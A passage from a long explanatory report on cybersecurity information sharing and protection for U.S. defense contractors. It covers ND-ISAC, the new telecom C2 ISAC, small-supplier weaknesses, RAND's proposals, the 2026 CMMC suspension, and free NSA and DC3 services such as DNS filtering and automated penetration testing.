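The coordinating council is the easiest to confuse with the ISAC, because the ISAC's staff run the council and the ISAC's executive director is automatically one of its vice chairs. The *Defense Industrial Base Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2024) forbids the council from charging dues and leaves the daily exchange of threat information to the ISAC. CISA publishes the council's member list, which includes Lockheed Martin and Microsoft but also JPMorgan Chase and NBC Universal. A company on that list doesn't necessarily belong to the ISAC.

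The charter placed the council under the advisory framework that the Department of Homeland Security abolished in March 2025. In July 2026 CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a new framework for advisory bodies (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The ISAC's members didn't need either framework to warn one another, because they weren't giving the government joint advice.

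### Membership and dues

Any company that does business with the Pentagon, directly or indirectly, can apply to join the ISAC, as can companies that provide services critical to the defense sector. ND-ISAC's *Who Can Join?* lists no requirement for a security clearance, so an uncleared machine shop that works only as a subcontractor is eligible. Banks, chemical companies and health companies with ties to the defense sector also take part.

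The association's membership pages invite companies to inquire but list neither prices nor the number of members. In 2024 it collected $2,914,000 in dues, according to a copy of its tax return published by Siviq, a site that compiles data on nonprofits. The equivalent association for health care, Health-ISAC, charges $2,400 a year to organizations with revenue under $100 million and $30,000 to those with $10 billion to $15 billion. If every member of the defense association paid $2,400, it would have about 1,200 members. If they paid an average of $10,000, it would have about 290. The true number could fall outside this range if the defense association's prices are very different, but even 1,200 members would be 1.5 percent of the 80,000 contractors that the reporting clause may cover.

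The same return shows that the ISAC had eight employees and spent about $2.2 million in total, roughly what the government's automated feed costs in two months. A staff that small can't investigate many attacks itself, so most of what a member learns has to come from other members.

### Sharing under a company's own name

ND-ISAC members generally share under their own names, whereas DCISE removes a victim's name before it warns anyone else. Members sign a mutual nondisclosure agreement and, according to ND-ISAC, can trust that neither the data nor the discussion around it will be shared further. ND-ISAC also has a secure portal where members can post anonymously.

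Suppose a rival of the aircraft-parts maker finds the fake supplier's domain in its logs, and one of its analysts posts the domain in the ISAC's online discussion space. An analyst at the parts maker finds the same domain in her own company's logs and asks what the hidden program did next. The rival's analyst replies that it waited two days and then tried stolen passwords on the rival's remote-access service. The parts maker's analyst now knows to check her own company's remote-access service, which she could not have learned from the domain alone. If the warning had been anonymous, she would have had nobody to ask, and she would have found it harder to judge the sender's competence.

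This works only if someone at each company follows the discussion. If members take the nondisclosure terms literally, a prime contractor can't forward a rival's warning to a subcontractor outside the group, just as it can't forward one from DCISE or a commercial vendor without permission.

Many sharing groups allow some exceptions through the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels that senders put on messages. Red restricts a message to the people in the conversation. Amber lets recipients pass it to colleagues and clients who need it, green allows sharing within the wider community, and clear allows publication. A sender who wants suppliers to block a domain can mark the domain green and the details of the break-in red.

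Members also meet in working groups on subjects such as remote access, insider threats, factory equipment and the protection of executives. According to ND-ISAC's *Working Groups*, members propose a group, and the staff review each proposal before the board approves it. One group spent months with Microsoft's engineers working out how a defense contractor should set up user accounts in Microsoft's cloud, and the association published the design. A company can learn from this work even if it has never been attacked.

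### Help for small suppliers

The association says the Defense Security Information Exchange "exists primarily for the traditional defense industry primes", and it stayed selective after the merger. A small supplier that joins the ISAC therefore probably won't be included in every discussion among the largest contractors.

ND-ISAC also offers help that may be more useful to a small contractor. Its *Membership Benefits* lists mentoring by companies with experienced security teams, training for analysts and help with the Pentagon's security requirements. The association also has a working group for small and medium-sized businesses. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *ND-ISAC Releases C3PAO Shopping Guide for Small & Medium-Sized Businesses* reported that it had published a guide to choosing one of the assessors who certify contractors' security. In that article, Steven Shirley, the association's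 executive director, advised small companies to find a "battle buddy" to help them, at the ISAC or elsewhere.

Nonmembers can get some of this material for free, including a list of the ten security measures the association considers most valuable. The association spends little on services it provides itself. According to its tax return, it spent about $67,000 in 2024 on its "CyberServices" program, which finds and arranges security services for companies.

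### Why a company might confide in a rival

The Pentagon is a contractor's customer and also sets and enforces its security rules, which can make companies reluctant to share information with it. Government Executive (2022) reported that David McKeown, then a senior Pentagon technology official, described "a little bit of reluctance" among companies to share with the department, because a company with an "abysmal" network would not want that to leak. He added that most of the vendors the Pentagon had assessed failed its security standards, so the worry applied to more than a few careless companies.

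A rival, unlike the government, can't cancel a contractor's contract or open a fraud investigation. It could embarrass the contractor by leaking news of a break-in, but it has probably told the group about its own break-ins and would not want those leaked. Security analysts who deal with each other every week also have a reason to keep what they hear confidential.

A contractor that shares with its rivals must still follow the reporting clause, which limits what it can keep from the Pentagon. Peer sharing offers the most privacy in the hours before a required report and in cases that never require one, such as a blocked attack or a suspicion that may prove unfounded. Early warnings are often most useful in these situations.

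A small supplier may feel safer telling the Pentagon than the ISAC, because its direct customers are prime contractors and some of them may be ISAC members. If a machine shop describes its unpatched server to the group, a customer that could replace the shop may read about it. The Pentagon's DCISE process hides the shop's name from the prime contractors.

In May 2024 the Pentagon encouraged all defense companies to join the ISAC, according to ND-ISAC. Shirley ran DC3 before the ISAC hired him as executive director, as Defense Daily's *National Defense ISAC Announces New Executive Director* noted. His background probably makes it easier for the ISAC to cooperate with the Pentagon, but it may not reassure a company that came to the ISAC to avoid the Pentagon.

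### Eight telecom companies make the same choice

On May 19, 2026, eight communications companies announced their own ISAC, the C2 ISAC. The founders are AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile, the cable companies Comcast, Charter and Cox, and the network operators Lumen and Zayo. Each company's head of information security sits on the first board, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026).

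The telecom industry already had an ISAC, dating from 1984, but it sits inside the government, at CISA. Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that this arrangement had made some companies hesitate to share. He said companies deliberate more about what they post when officials are present, and "can be a little more raw and early" among themselves. Companies had held back signs of minor activity that later proved to be part of something larger.

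Clancy's account fits the contractors' history, though he was promoting a new organization and had reason to stress the old one's faults. The contractors modeled their exchange on a telecom forum that included the government, and it then grew into an association that did not. Two decades later, the telecom companies set up an industry-only group too. Both industries kept their government channels. The C2 ISAC's members plan to talk freely among themselves and then send the useful parts to federal agencies, so officials may get the information later and in less detail than if they had joined the discussions.

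The new group also starts with a handful of large companies, as the contractors' exchange did. Clancy said it would not be fully effective until it had more members, but the founders had set no timetable for admitting them.

### Free riding and the size of the club

In a hypothetical group of 21 companies, each discovers one new threat a month. Writing up a warning and having a lawyer check it costs the sender $2,000, and the warning is worth $500 to each of the other 20. If everyone shares, each company spends $2,000 and gets $10,000 worth of warnings. But a company that reads and never posts gets the same $10,000 and spends nothing, so if all 21 reason this way, nobody posts.

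Named sharing helps with this problem because members can see who contributes. They can press a silent member to do more, or leave it out of a smaller group within the association that discusses the most valuable findings. But a small supplier may contribute little because it has no analysts, and a rule that rewards contributions would exclude the companies that most need help.

Larger groups also have more trouble keeping secrets. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking something each year, a group of 30 has about a 26 percent chance of at least one leak, and a group of 300 has a 95 percent chance. Large contractors therefore have a security reason to keep their group small, but the subcontractors left out are worse off.

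Competitors who meet regularly also have to worry about antitrust law. A conversation about the cost of a security measure could drift into what each company plans to charge the Pentagon for it. The coordinating council's charter requires organizers to warn participants about antitrust law and record that they acknowledged the warning. The 2015 sharing law eases this worry while it is in force. Kate Kuehn of the National Technology Security Coalition, a trade group for security executives, told Cybersecurity Dive that without the law's protections, "it puts it in the hands of the lawyers".

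Even without legal worries, companies have to decide how much of an incident to describe. Industry witnesses at a 2019 Senate hearing acknowledged a tension between sharing threat information and protecting competitive information, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity Holds Hearing*. They agreed that sharing within the industry had improved, but they also raised the idea of a centralized Pentagon initiative to send contractors timely threat data, which suggests they did not consider peer sharing enough.

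Competing contractors can warn one another only about attacks that have reached at least one of them. DCISE shares both classified and unclassified information, according to DC3's *DIB Cybersecurity DCISE*, while the ISAC's list of benefits includes government advisories but no classified intelligence. A company that belongs to both needs authorization to repost DCISE's warnings to the ISAC.

### Evidence that peer sharing improves security

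ND-ISAC describes its community as highly active and trusting, but that is an association's description of itself, not a measurement of attacks prevented.

Clancy gave Cybersecurity Dive two more specific examples of sharing through the telecom companies' existing ties. T-Mobile found signs of SIM boxes, devices that send spam calls and messages, and told other carriers, which used the information to find and block boxes on their own networks. The server controlling a box may be on a different carrier's network, so one company often can't trace the whole operation alone. Another operator also taught Clancy a technique for dealing with residential proxies, which route an attacker's traffic through ordinary homes. These are one participant's recollections, but they describe help that a list of domains couldn't have provided. Because both examples predate the C2 ISAC, they are better evidence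 for sharing among rivals in general than for excluding the government.

The oil and gas security manager whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed is another witness in favor of peers, though only on their speed.

The National Defense ISAC's income from dues and services rose from $2.0 million in 2019 to $2.9 million in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *National Defense Information Sharing And Analysis Center*. Members apparently think the ISAC is worth paying for, which is indirect evidence of its value. That value could be protection from attacks, but it could also be help with compliance or useful contacts, and the dues are probably too small for a large contractor to examine closely.

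The ISAC for state and local governments is a harsher test because it used to be free. It had about 19,000 members before it lost its federal funding and introduced paid membership in 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*. The organization later celebrated reaching 5,000 members under the new model. Many towns may have valued the service but been unable to afford it, and others may have signed up when it was free and never read its emails.

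Comparing breaches at members and nonmembers could easily mislead, although it would be more direct. Companies with good security teams are more likely to join, which would make the ISAC look effective even if it did nothing. They are also more likely to notice a break-in, which would make members' record look worse. A fairer test would count, for each warning, how many members found the attacker it described in their logs, or blocked it, before hearing about it from any other source.

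## 2017–2020: Small subcontractors become the main worry

The Pentagon's program and the contractors' association both began with large companies. Between 2017 and 2020, officials and researchers grew more worried about those companies' small subcontractors, which held valuable military information but could do little to protect it.

In June 2018 the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center. The stolen data included material on Sea Dragon, a project to develop a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, according to Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018). The hackers also took submarine communications data, according to Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018).

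The contractor had kept all this on an unclassified network. Officials said the material would count as classified once combined, according to HeraldNet's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, a reprint of the Post's story. For example, one file might give a missile's diameter and another its fuel load. Neither would reveal much alone, but an engineer with both could start to estimate the missile's range.

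Officials didn't name the contractor, so the case can't show whether small companies are easier targets. A Navy spokesman cited the rules that require companies to report such incidents. The Navy could learn from these reports what hackers had stolen, but only after the theft.

### The Navy's 2019 review

That October, after several losses of classified and sensitive information, the Secretary of the Navy ordered an independent review. The resulting *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) drew on 85 interviews and 31 site visits. It described contractors as "under cyber siege" and concluded that the Navy and the Pentagon knew of only a very small share of the incidents. The Navy had relied on information sharing and companies' own reports to learn about its suppliers' weaknesses and breaches, and the review concluded that this "after the fact system has demonstrably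 failed."

This is the reviewers' informed judgment, since they did not investigate individual thefts. They also supported warning companies, and thought the Navy had told contractors too little about the threat, partly because it classified what it knew so highly. They argued that companies would defend their designs out of self-interest if the Navy warned them "early and often". That is plausible for a company with money and security staff, but a machine shop that is just as eager to protect its designs may have neither.

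The reviewers also called for stricter enforcement, with individuals held personally accountable for meeting the required standards. Contractors had suffered "a flood of breaches" despite the reporting clause (Crowell & Moring, *Navy Identifies Defense Industrial Base Cyber Shortcomings in New Report*, 2019).

### How the numbers grow down the supply chain

In an example from the NSA, 25 prime companies have 18,476 second-tier suppliers, an average of about 740 each, and 229,562 third-tier suppliers. Even if the Pentagon reached every prime company and second-tier supplier, it would miss more than nine in ten of these companies.

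Most of these suppliers are small. In 2025, Bailey Bickley, who leads the NSA's work on protecting contractors, showed an audience a photograph of a small, cluttered office to illustrate what a defense contractor can look like, according to Defense One's *Small defense firms are tempting targets for nation-state hackers* (2025).

A prime contractor often can't find out who supplies its direct suppliers, because companies treat their supplier lists as trade secrets. For example, the aircraft-parts maker's coating firm might send some of its work to a family business with an unusual chemical process. If the coating firm named that business, the parts maker could hire it directly. *Unclassified and Secure* (Gonzales, Harting and colleagues, 2020), a study from the research organization RAND, noted that some small companies don't even know they belong to a military supply chain. The family business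 may be one of them if its orders show only a part number and a delivery date.

War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) says that prime contractors manage the risks they can see, while weaknesses build up in the lower tiers. Neither prime contractors nor the Pentagon have a complete list of suppliers, so they can't warn the ones they don't know about.

The reporting clause doesn't fully solve this, because contractors pass it down to subcontractors along with the government's sensitive information. Gonzales and colleagues pointed out that many subcontractors' businesses depend on their own secrets, such as a manufacturing method or a piece of software. The clause can miss these secrets because they originate with the subcontractor.

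### Why threat sharing helps small suppliers least

Threat reports are of little use to a company with nobody to read them. Gonzales and colleagues cited a survey of 22 small and medium-sized businesses, with a median of 80 employees, that averaged one cybersecurity employee each. A third paid outsiders to handle their security. The survey was very small and didn't focus on defense contractors.

Before 2024, the clearance requirement kept most suppliers out of the DIB Cybersecurity Program, and the paperwork could be a burden even for those that qualified. In a small company, the person filling in the forms might also run payroll. Gonzales and colleagues wrote in their summary that users needed a Common Access Card, the Pentagon's identity card, which many contractors lacked. Elsewhere they acknowledged that a digital certificate would also work. Companies could buy one, so the barrier was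 lower than they had described it in the summary. They added that some of the most valuable information passed through personal connections, which small companies were less likely to have.

Old or basic equipment limits what a supplier can do with a warning. The RAND researchers describe a typical small contractor as having a simple firewall, installing software updates by hand and using antivirus programs that recognize only known malicious files. It probably has no system for collecting and searching records from across its network. The company might manage to block a domain reported by DCISE, but it couldn't easily find out whether one of its computers had contacted that domain three weeks earlier. The researchers based this description largely on assumptions about what small companies can afford, not on inspections.

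Factory machines pose a further problem. A cutting machine can outlast its control software by many years. If the software's maker has stopped issuing updates, an owner who is warned about a flaw must either isolate the machine from the network or replace it.

Many small companies first learn of an intrusion when the FBI contacts them, according to Gonzales and colleagues. A call that identifies the infected computer could help a machine shop more than a list of a thousand malicious domains, because the shop wouldn't need an analyst to use the information. But someone has to detect the intrusion first and know whom to call.

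### What security costs a small company

Contractors had until December 31, 2017, to meet the more than 100 security requirements that accompany the reporting clause. In May 2019 the cybersecurity company Sera-Brynn published a study finding that the smallest companies had the most trouble, but even the large ones fell well short. Gonzales and colleagues cite the study in their summary for the claim that no defense company had fully met the requirements. In their conclusion, they say only that no outside assessor had certified any company as having done so. The weaker claim is safer, because the Pentagon had no certification process at the time and nobody had inspected the whole industry. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general also found that contractors were struggling with the requirements and that the Pentagon could not verify their compliance.

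The RAND researchers' cost estimates help explain why. They assumed that a defense company spends 4.7 percent of its revenue on information technology, and that a typical company spends about 6 percent of that on security. A contractor with $10 million in revenue would therefore spend about $28,000 a year on security. The researchers recommended spending 22 percent of the technology budget, or about $103,000 for the same contractor.

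Even the higher figure would not pay for one specialist. Gonzales and colleagues estimated that a specialist costs $131,396 a year, including benefits, but this is probably too low. They added 33.6 percent to a median salary of $98,350, while the statistic they cited gives benefits as 33.6 percent of total compensation rather than of salary. On that basis, a specialist would cost about $148,000 a year, not including security software.

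These figures are rough. The recommended 22 percent is the midpoint between one adviser's target of 14 percent and the 30 percent or more that hacked companies tend to spend. RAND also heard from four contractors, and the only one with revenue under about $100 million employed nine security specialists. That company was at the top of RAND's range for small firms, so it is weak evidence about a forty-person shop, but it shows that some contractors spend far more than the averages imply.

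### RAND's plan for government-backed protection

Gonzales and colleagues proposed a voluntary program in which the Pentagon would buy security tools in bulk and offer them to contractors free or at a discount. In return, contractors would let the tools send information about their networks to a security center for the defense industrial base.

Suppose the coating firm joined. Its monitoring software would send the center records of the firm's network connections and any security alerts, after removing employees' personal details and the contents of files. Analysts at the center might notice one of the firm's computers contacting a domain that had also appeared on a radar maker's network. They could then tell the firm which computer to disconnect. The firm wouldn't need to notice the intrusion itself or read a weekly list of indicators, though someone would still have to act on the advice.

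The researchers offered two ways to run the center:

| | Pentagon-run center | Commercial centers |
|---|---|---|
| Who connects to contractors' networks | The Pentagon | Security companies that the Pentagon pays |
| What the Pentagon receives | Data directly from contractors | Data combined from the commercial centers |
| Main advantage | Fewer centers to build and run | Less risk of a company's private data reaching the Pentagon |
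| Main drawback | Companies may not want their customer connected to their networks | Probably more expensive |

Under either arrangement, a contractor could move its sensitive files off its own premises to a protected cloud service. The researchers thought this might be the most cost-effective choice, since the cloud provider would install updates for everyone. But it would also put many companies' files in one place. The plan would separate the companies from one another, but a flaw in the shared system could still expose a great many of them.

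The Pentagon would decide who qualified by requiring each company to declare whether it and its direct suppliers held controlled unclassified information. The Pentagon would then have two declarations about each subcontractor, one from the subcontractor and one from its customer. The declarations would go only to the Pentagon, so a prime contractor would learn nothing about its suppliers' suppliers.

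The researchers also tried to address companies' fear of investigation. The center would operate apart from law enforcement, outside auditors could check how it handled data, and no agency could use what companies submitted in court. These protections would go further than those for ordinary incident reports, which investigators may use.

An obvious objection is that taxpayers would pay to protect companies that profit from military work. Gonzales and colleagues answered that these companies face foreign governments with far greater resources, and that the state already provides police to protect businesses from ordinary criminals. The comparison is reasonable, although police forces don't usually pay for a business's own security equipment. The researchers left a detailed cost estimate for later work and conceded that the Pentagon couldn't give the tools to every company. A supplier of commodity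 parts might not qualify, even if an attacker could use its network to reach a customer. The researchers also wanted more study of whether the tools could reliably remove private information before sending data to the center.

### Compulsory sharing and threat hunting

In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to propose a national strategy for cyberspace, recommended a law requiring defense contractors to take part in a threat-sharing program. It also recommended threat hunting on their networks, in which specialists search for intruders that automatic alarms have missed.

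Low participation is the best argument for compulsory sharing. Fewer than 2 percent of eligible companies take part in the DIB Cybersecurity Program. The rest don't receive its warnings, and they share only the incidents they are required to report. Compulsory membership would bring in more information only from companies able to detect something worth sharing. A machine shop without an analyst would receive the warnings but have no one to interpret them.

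The 2015 sharing law is also an obstacle. Gonzales and colleagues read it as barring agencies from making a contract conditional on the exchange of threat information, so Congress would probably have to write an exception for defense contractors.

Threat hunting could do more for a small supplier, because the hunters bring the skills it lacks. It could also find breaches that nobody would otherwise report. But the hunters' findings could expose a company to a False Claims Act case, a risk that may also discourage voluntary reports. Companies with mostly civilian customers have even more reason to object to government specialists searching their networks.

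The number of companies is another difficulty. With each team searching one company a week for 50 weeks a year, the Pentagon would need 1,600 teams to search all of the roughly 80,000 eligible companies annually. It would have to choose a small fraction of them, and it would first need to know which suppliers held the most valuable information. In the defense act for fiscal 2021, Congress asked the Pentagon to study both proposals but imposed neither.

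### Compulsory certification

The Pentagon put more of its effort into checking companies' defenses. Companies had been certifying for themselves that they met the security requirements. In 2019 the Pentagon began developing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require many contractors to prove they met the requirements before winning certain contracts.

Certification could help with the problem of invisible suppliers. A buyer that knows nothing about computer security can ask a supplier for a certificate, and that supplier can ask the same of its own suppliers, so nobody has to reveal a full list.

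The first draft had five levels, which the Pentagon later reduced to three. Level 1 covers basic contract information. According to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, Level 2 applies to companies that handle controlled unclassified information, and Level 3 to those working on high-priority programs that sophisticated attackers are likely to target. Government assessors check Level 3 companies. Many Level 2 companies were to hire a program-approved private assessor.

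Officials knew early that the cost could be a problem. In August 2019 the Pentagon's top purchasing official said the department was "extremely concerned" about supporting small businesses. The following year, Gonzales and colleagues warned that most small contractors, and many medium-sized ones, might not be able to afford the defenses that certification would require. They intended their plan for free tools to accompany certification and help suppliers meet the standard.

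Passing an assessment also doesn't prove that a company can stop a foreign intelligence service. An assessor can confirm that the coating firm has a system for recording suspicious activity, but not that anyone will review the records later. Bayer and colleagues had criticized the Navy's own security culture for valuing "compliance over outcomes", and the same criticism could apply to certification.

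### The halt in July 2026

The Pentagon planned to introduce certification in four phases. The first began on November 10, 2025, and let companies assess themselves. The second would have started a year later and required many Level 2 companies to pass an outside assessment before competing for contracts.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase and later milestones while it reviewed the whole program, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements and Launches Review* (2026). The Department of War website gives the aims as getting new equipment to the military faster, lowering barriers for smaller and newer contractors, and replacing "bureaucratic compliance" with more flexible security measures. The self-assessment rules and the security requirements themselves stayed in force.

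Officials gave high costs and a shortage of assessors as practical reasons for the halt, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites estimates of more than $7 billion for small businesses' cost of compliance. The Pentagon also cited Small Business Administration data indicating that the cost had discouraged some innovative companies from military work, according to Reed Smith's *CMMC slows down*.

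The number of direct Pentagon contractors fell by 28 percent between fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2022, according to *The ‘Shrinking’ Defense Industrial Base*, a study in the Defense Acquisition Research Journal. Certification can't explain most of the loss, because this decline came before the first phase of certification and started before the Pentagon had announced the program. The cost of the underlying security requirements, or the expectation of having to pay for an assessment, may have contributed in later years. The count leaves out subcontractors, so it doesn't show how many of the smallest suppliers left.

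Critics of the halt asked how the Pentagon would now verify that contractors protected its information, as Alspach (2026) reported in *CMMC*. MorseCorp's inflated score for its own security shows why they worry. An outside assessment would have had a good chance of catching an error that large before the Pentagon relied on the score. Without outside assessments, the Pentagon depends more on audits, employees who come forward, and the threat of a False Claims Act case.

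A task force had 60 days to recommend changes, and the Pentagon accepted public comments until August 14, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* (2026). Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* reports that the Pentagon received 997 responses. On September 3 the Pentagon formally ordered its contracting officers to remove outside assessments from solicitations and contracts, according to Bright Defense's *CMMC Phase 2 Certification Rollout Suspended* (2026). The suspension was still in force in early October, after the task force's 60 days had run out.

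## 2020–2026: Free protective services from the NSA and the Cyber Crime Center

Certification requires small contractors to have certain defenses, but someone still has to install and run them. In the spring of 2020, while the Pentagon was designing its certification program, the NSA began a pilot in which a private company ran one such defense for several contractors. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told Defense One (2020) that the company filtered the contractors' domain lookups.

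The NSA and DC3 have since added other free services that find weaknesses or block attacks for contractors. Those that block attacks work even if nobody at the company has time to read an emailed warning from DCISE. The new services haven't replaced the warnings, and DCISE issued 170,503 indicators in 2025, up from 64,399 the year before, according to DC3's 2025 annual report.

### The NSA's office for companies

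The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in December 2020, according to AFCEA's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos*. The law restricts the NSA's monitoring of domestic networks, and the center's Bailey Bickley told ClearanceJobs that the agency "rightly" lacks a view of how foreign hackers target American companies. Contractors can give it part of that view by agreeing to share data. The center can exchange information with them under section 1642b of the 2019 defense authorization act and a 2020 delegation of authority within the Pentagon, according to NSA (2024).

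Any company with an active Pentagon contract or subcontract, or with access to the Pentagon's nonpublic information, qualifies for the services, according to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*. Companies don't need a security clearance, so a machine shop without one can join. An AI company whose models the military uses can also join, and Bickley mentioned this kind of contractor in a 2025 talk.

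A company applies by email, the NSA checks that it qualifies, and the company signs a short agreement. Commercial providers then help set up the services. The NSA says this can take less than 30 minutes, though Bickley said it more often takes a couple of days because of emails and scheduling. The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer pays the providers.

### How the filter handles one lookup

Suppose the aircraft-parts maker has enrolled, and its technician has set the firewall to send lookups leaving the building to the NSA's filtering vendor. The hidden program from the fake invoice is running on the buyer's computer.

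The hidden program looks up the numerical address of its operator's domain. The company's lookup server doesn't have the address, so it passes the request to the vendor. The vendor compares the domain with commercial lists of malicious domains and with a list from the NSA. If the domain is on any of these lists, the vendor blocks the lookup, and the program can't reach its operator through that domain. Otherwise, the vendor returns the address and the program connects.

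The method closely resembles the sinkholing that internet providers offered contractors in 2011, but it is free to the customer and open to companies without clearances. Like sinkholing, it can't stop a program that contacts a numerical address directly. An attacker can also program the malware to use a different lookup server, unless the company's firewall prevents that. Someone still has to clean the infected computer, and if the vendor sees only the company's shared internet address, the technician must first search the company's logs to find the machine.

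Neuberger said NSA analysis had found that filtering domain lookups could hinder 92 percent of malware attacks. That is probably the share of attacks that use a lookup at some stage. A filter would stop fewer in practice, because it recognizes only the domains on its lists.

### How secret knowledge protects a company that never sees it

The NSA adds hundreds of indicators a week to the filter, according to its review of 2023. The indicators come from the agency's interception of foreign communications, its own analysis, and tips from companies, other agencies and allied governments.

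Suppose the NSA reads a hacking group's messages and finds a domain that the group has registered but not yet used. The vendor can protect the parts maker with the domain alone, without the messages, the group's name or an explanation of how the NSA got access. The parts maker can benefit from a blocked lookup without learning the domain.

The hackers may notice that their malware never calls back from certain companies. But the filter also contains commercial lists, so they can't easily tell whether the NSA or a security vendor found the domain. This makes it less risky for the NSA to use what it knows. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services could give its classified indicators only to accredited providers, but the NSA describes the indicators in its filter as nonpublic and can give them to a commercial vendor that serves any number of small companies.

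As with Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, however, the customer never sees the list and so can't judge how useful it is.

### Scanning from the outside

The NSA's second service looks for weaknesses in the systems that a company exposes to the internet, such as its mail server or the gateway its employees use to log in from home. Because companies forget about some of these systems, the service first makes an inventory of them all, then scans each for known flaws. The company receives a list of repairs, ordered by how serious each flaw is and whether attackers are exploiting it.

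The order matters because the lists can be long. By the end of 2023 the service had found 312,000 exposed systems and 1.3 million vulnerabilities. If all of the roughly 600 companies then enrolled with the NSA used it, the average was more than 2,000 vulnerabilities per company.

In 2023 the NSA also began tracking when foreign hackers start exploiting publicly known flaws. Suppose the parts maker's remote-access gateway has a two-year-old flaw that its technician has never had time to fix. When the NSA learns that a Chinese group has begun using the flaw, it searches its inventory, finds the gateway and alerts the company. The technician then knows which of 2,000 possible repairs is urgent. The NSA sent more than 550 such notices and got replies to 80 percent of them, though a reply doesn't prove that the company fixed the flaw.

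The scanning service also helped uncover a Chinese campaign against several contractors that used a previously unknown flaw in Citrix network equipment. The NSA made the campaign public when Citrix released a fix. Independent researchers found that the number of vulnerable servers in the United States and allied countries fell by almost 25 percent within days, leaving about three-quarters still exposed.

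### Automated penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorized attack on a company's network. Specialists usually charge for it, and a small company might go years between tests. The NSA provides software called NodeZero, made by the security company Horizon3.ai, that lets a company run the tests itself without expertise.

The user can start the software outside the network, or inside it with or without a password. The software then tries to combine small weaknesses. For example, it might find a printer that still has its factory password, use the printer to obtain the technician's password, and discover that the same password opens the server with the wing drawings. It reports the route it took and how to close that route. After the technician makes the repair, the software repeats the attack to check that it now fails.

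Snehal Antani, Horizon3.ai's chief executive, said the software needed a median of 13 minutes to take control of the system that manages all the accounts on a network, usually in five to seven steps. Most of the stolen logins required no advanced technique, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA’s Free Cyber Services Program* (2025). At one research company, a test took five minutes to reach more than three million files, some about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers.

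These penetration tests began as one of four pilots in 2023. The other three filtered malicious email, searched for hidden intruders and checked companies' cloud settings. Of the four, only penetration testing is on the NSA's current list of main services. Companies can ask about other pilots, but a contractor that enrolls today can't count on the NSA to filter malicious email, such as a fake invoice.

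### Direct exchanges with NSA analysts

Companies with security analysts can also receive unclassified but nonpublic intelligence from the NSA through a secure channel that works as a phone app. Their analysts can use it to ask questions and report what they find. In fiscal 2024 the center had more than 800 such channels and about 35,000 exchanges, according to the NSA's review of that year. Each channel averaged about one exchange every eight days.

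The NSA learns from these exchanges too. In one case, several companies' tips helped it discover hackers probing contractors' networks for a known flaw, and it warned the contractors before any detectable break-in. In another, a cybersecurity company reported a campaign that used deception to target contractors' employees, and the center alerted the affected companies.

Like DCISE's warnings, this service requires someone at the company to take part, which is a drawback for small companies. The NSA uses it mainly with large contractors and with technology companies that can protect many customers at once.

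### DC3's monitoring and reviews

DC3's monitoring service, DCISE³ (pronounced "dice cubed"), uses public and government information to score the traffic sources and destinations in contractors' firewall logs. It examines connections as well as domain lookups, so it could catch a program that avoids the NSA's filter by contacting a numerical address. According to Kalka's 2026 briefing, the service covers more than 350 firewalls, with 46,000 threats blocked a month, or about 130 per firewall.

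In 2024 DC3 also launched ENSITE, which puts sensors on a company's network to watch the flow of encrypted data. Encryption hides the contents, but a sensor can still record where the data goes and how much is sent. If a computer that normally sends a few megabytes a day sends 20 gigabytes overnight to an unfamiliar server, the system can raise an alarm even if nobody has listed that server as malicious.

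DC3's resilience review is a structured survey of a company's security in ten areas, with recommendations at the end. The company can complete it alone or with DC3's help. Another service, adversary emulation, tests whether an attacker could exploit the company's equipment and procedures, for example by sending its employees a fake phishing email. DC3 completed 12 resilience reviews in 2024, according to its annual report. At that rate, it would need more than a century to review all of the roughly 1,300 members of the DIB Cybersecurity Program.

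### Volunteer hackers and the vulnerability disclosure program

Since June 2024, DC3 has also offered contractors a program in which independent security researchers look for flaws in public websites and other systems that a company volunteers. DC3 runs it with DCSA. Companies can take part without joining the DIB Cybersecurity Program.

When a researcher reports a flaw, DC3 checks that it is real, sometimes by carrying out a harmless version of the attack. It then tells the company and tests the fix. People can find problems that automated scans miss. A scan might confirm that the parts maker's ordering website runs up-to-date software, while a researcher notices that changing one digit in the web address displays another customer's order.

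DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026) reports that researchers submitted 231 vulnerabilities in 2025, of which DC3 considered 128 worth acting on. It also reports 128 successful repairs and 29 unsuccessful attempts. The most common problems were sites that disclosed information by mistake and systems that broke basic principles of secure design.

### Enrollment

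The NSA center grew quickly from a small base:

| Date | Partners | Companies using the services |
|---|---|---|
| First anniversary | More than 100 | Not given |
| End of 2023 | More than 750 | More than 600 |
| May 2024 | More than 1,000 | Not given |
| End of fiscal 2024 | More than 1,300 | 1,000 |

ExecutiveGov reported at the first anniversary that the center had begun the year with ten partners, but the NSA later said it began with one. The partner counts also include companies that only exchange intelligence with the NSA, and the 2023 figure includes government bodies.

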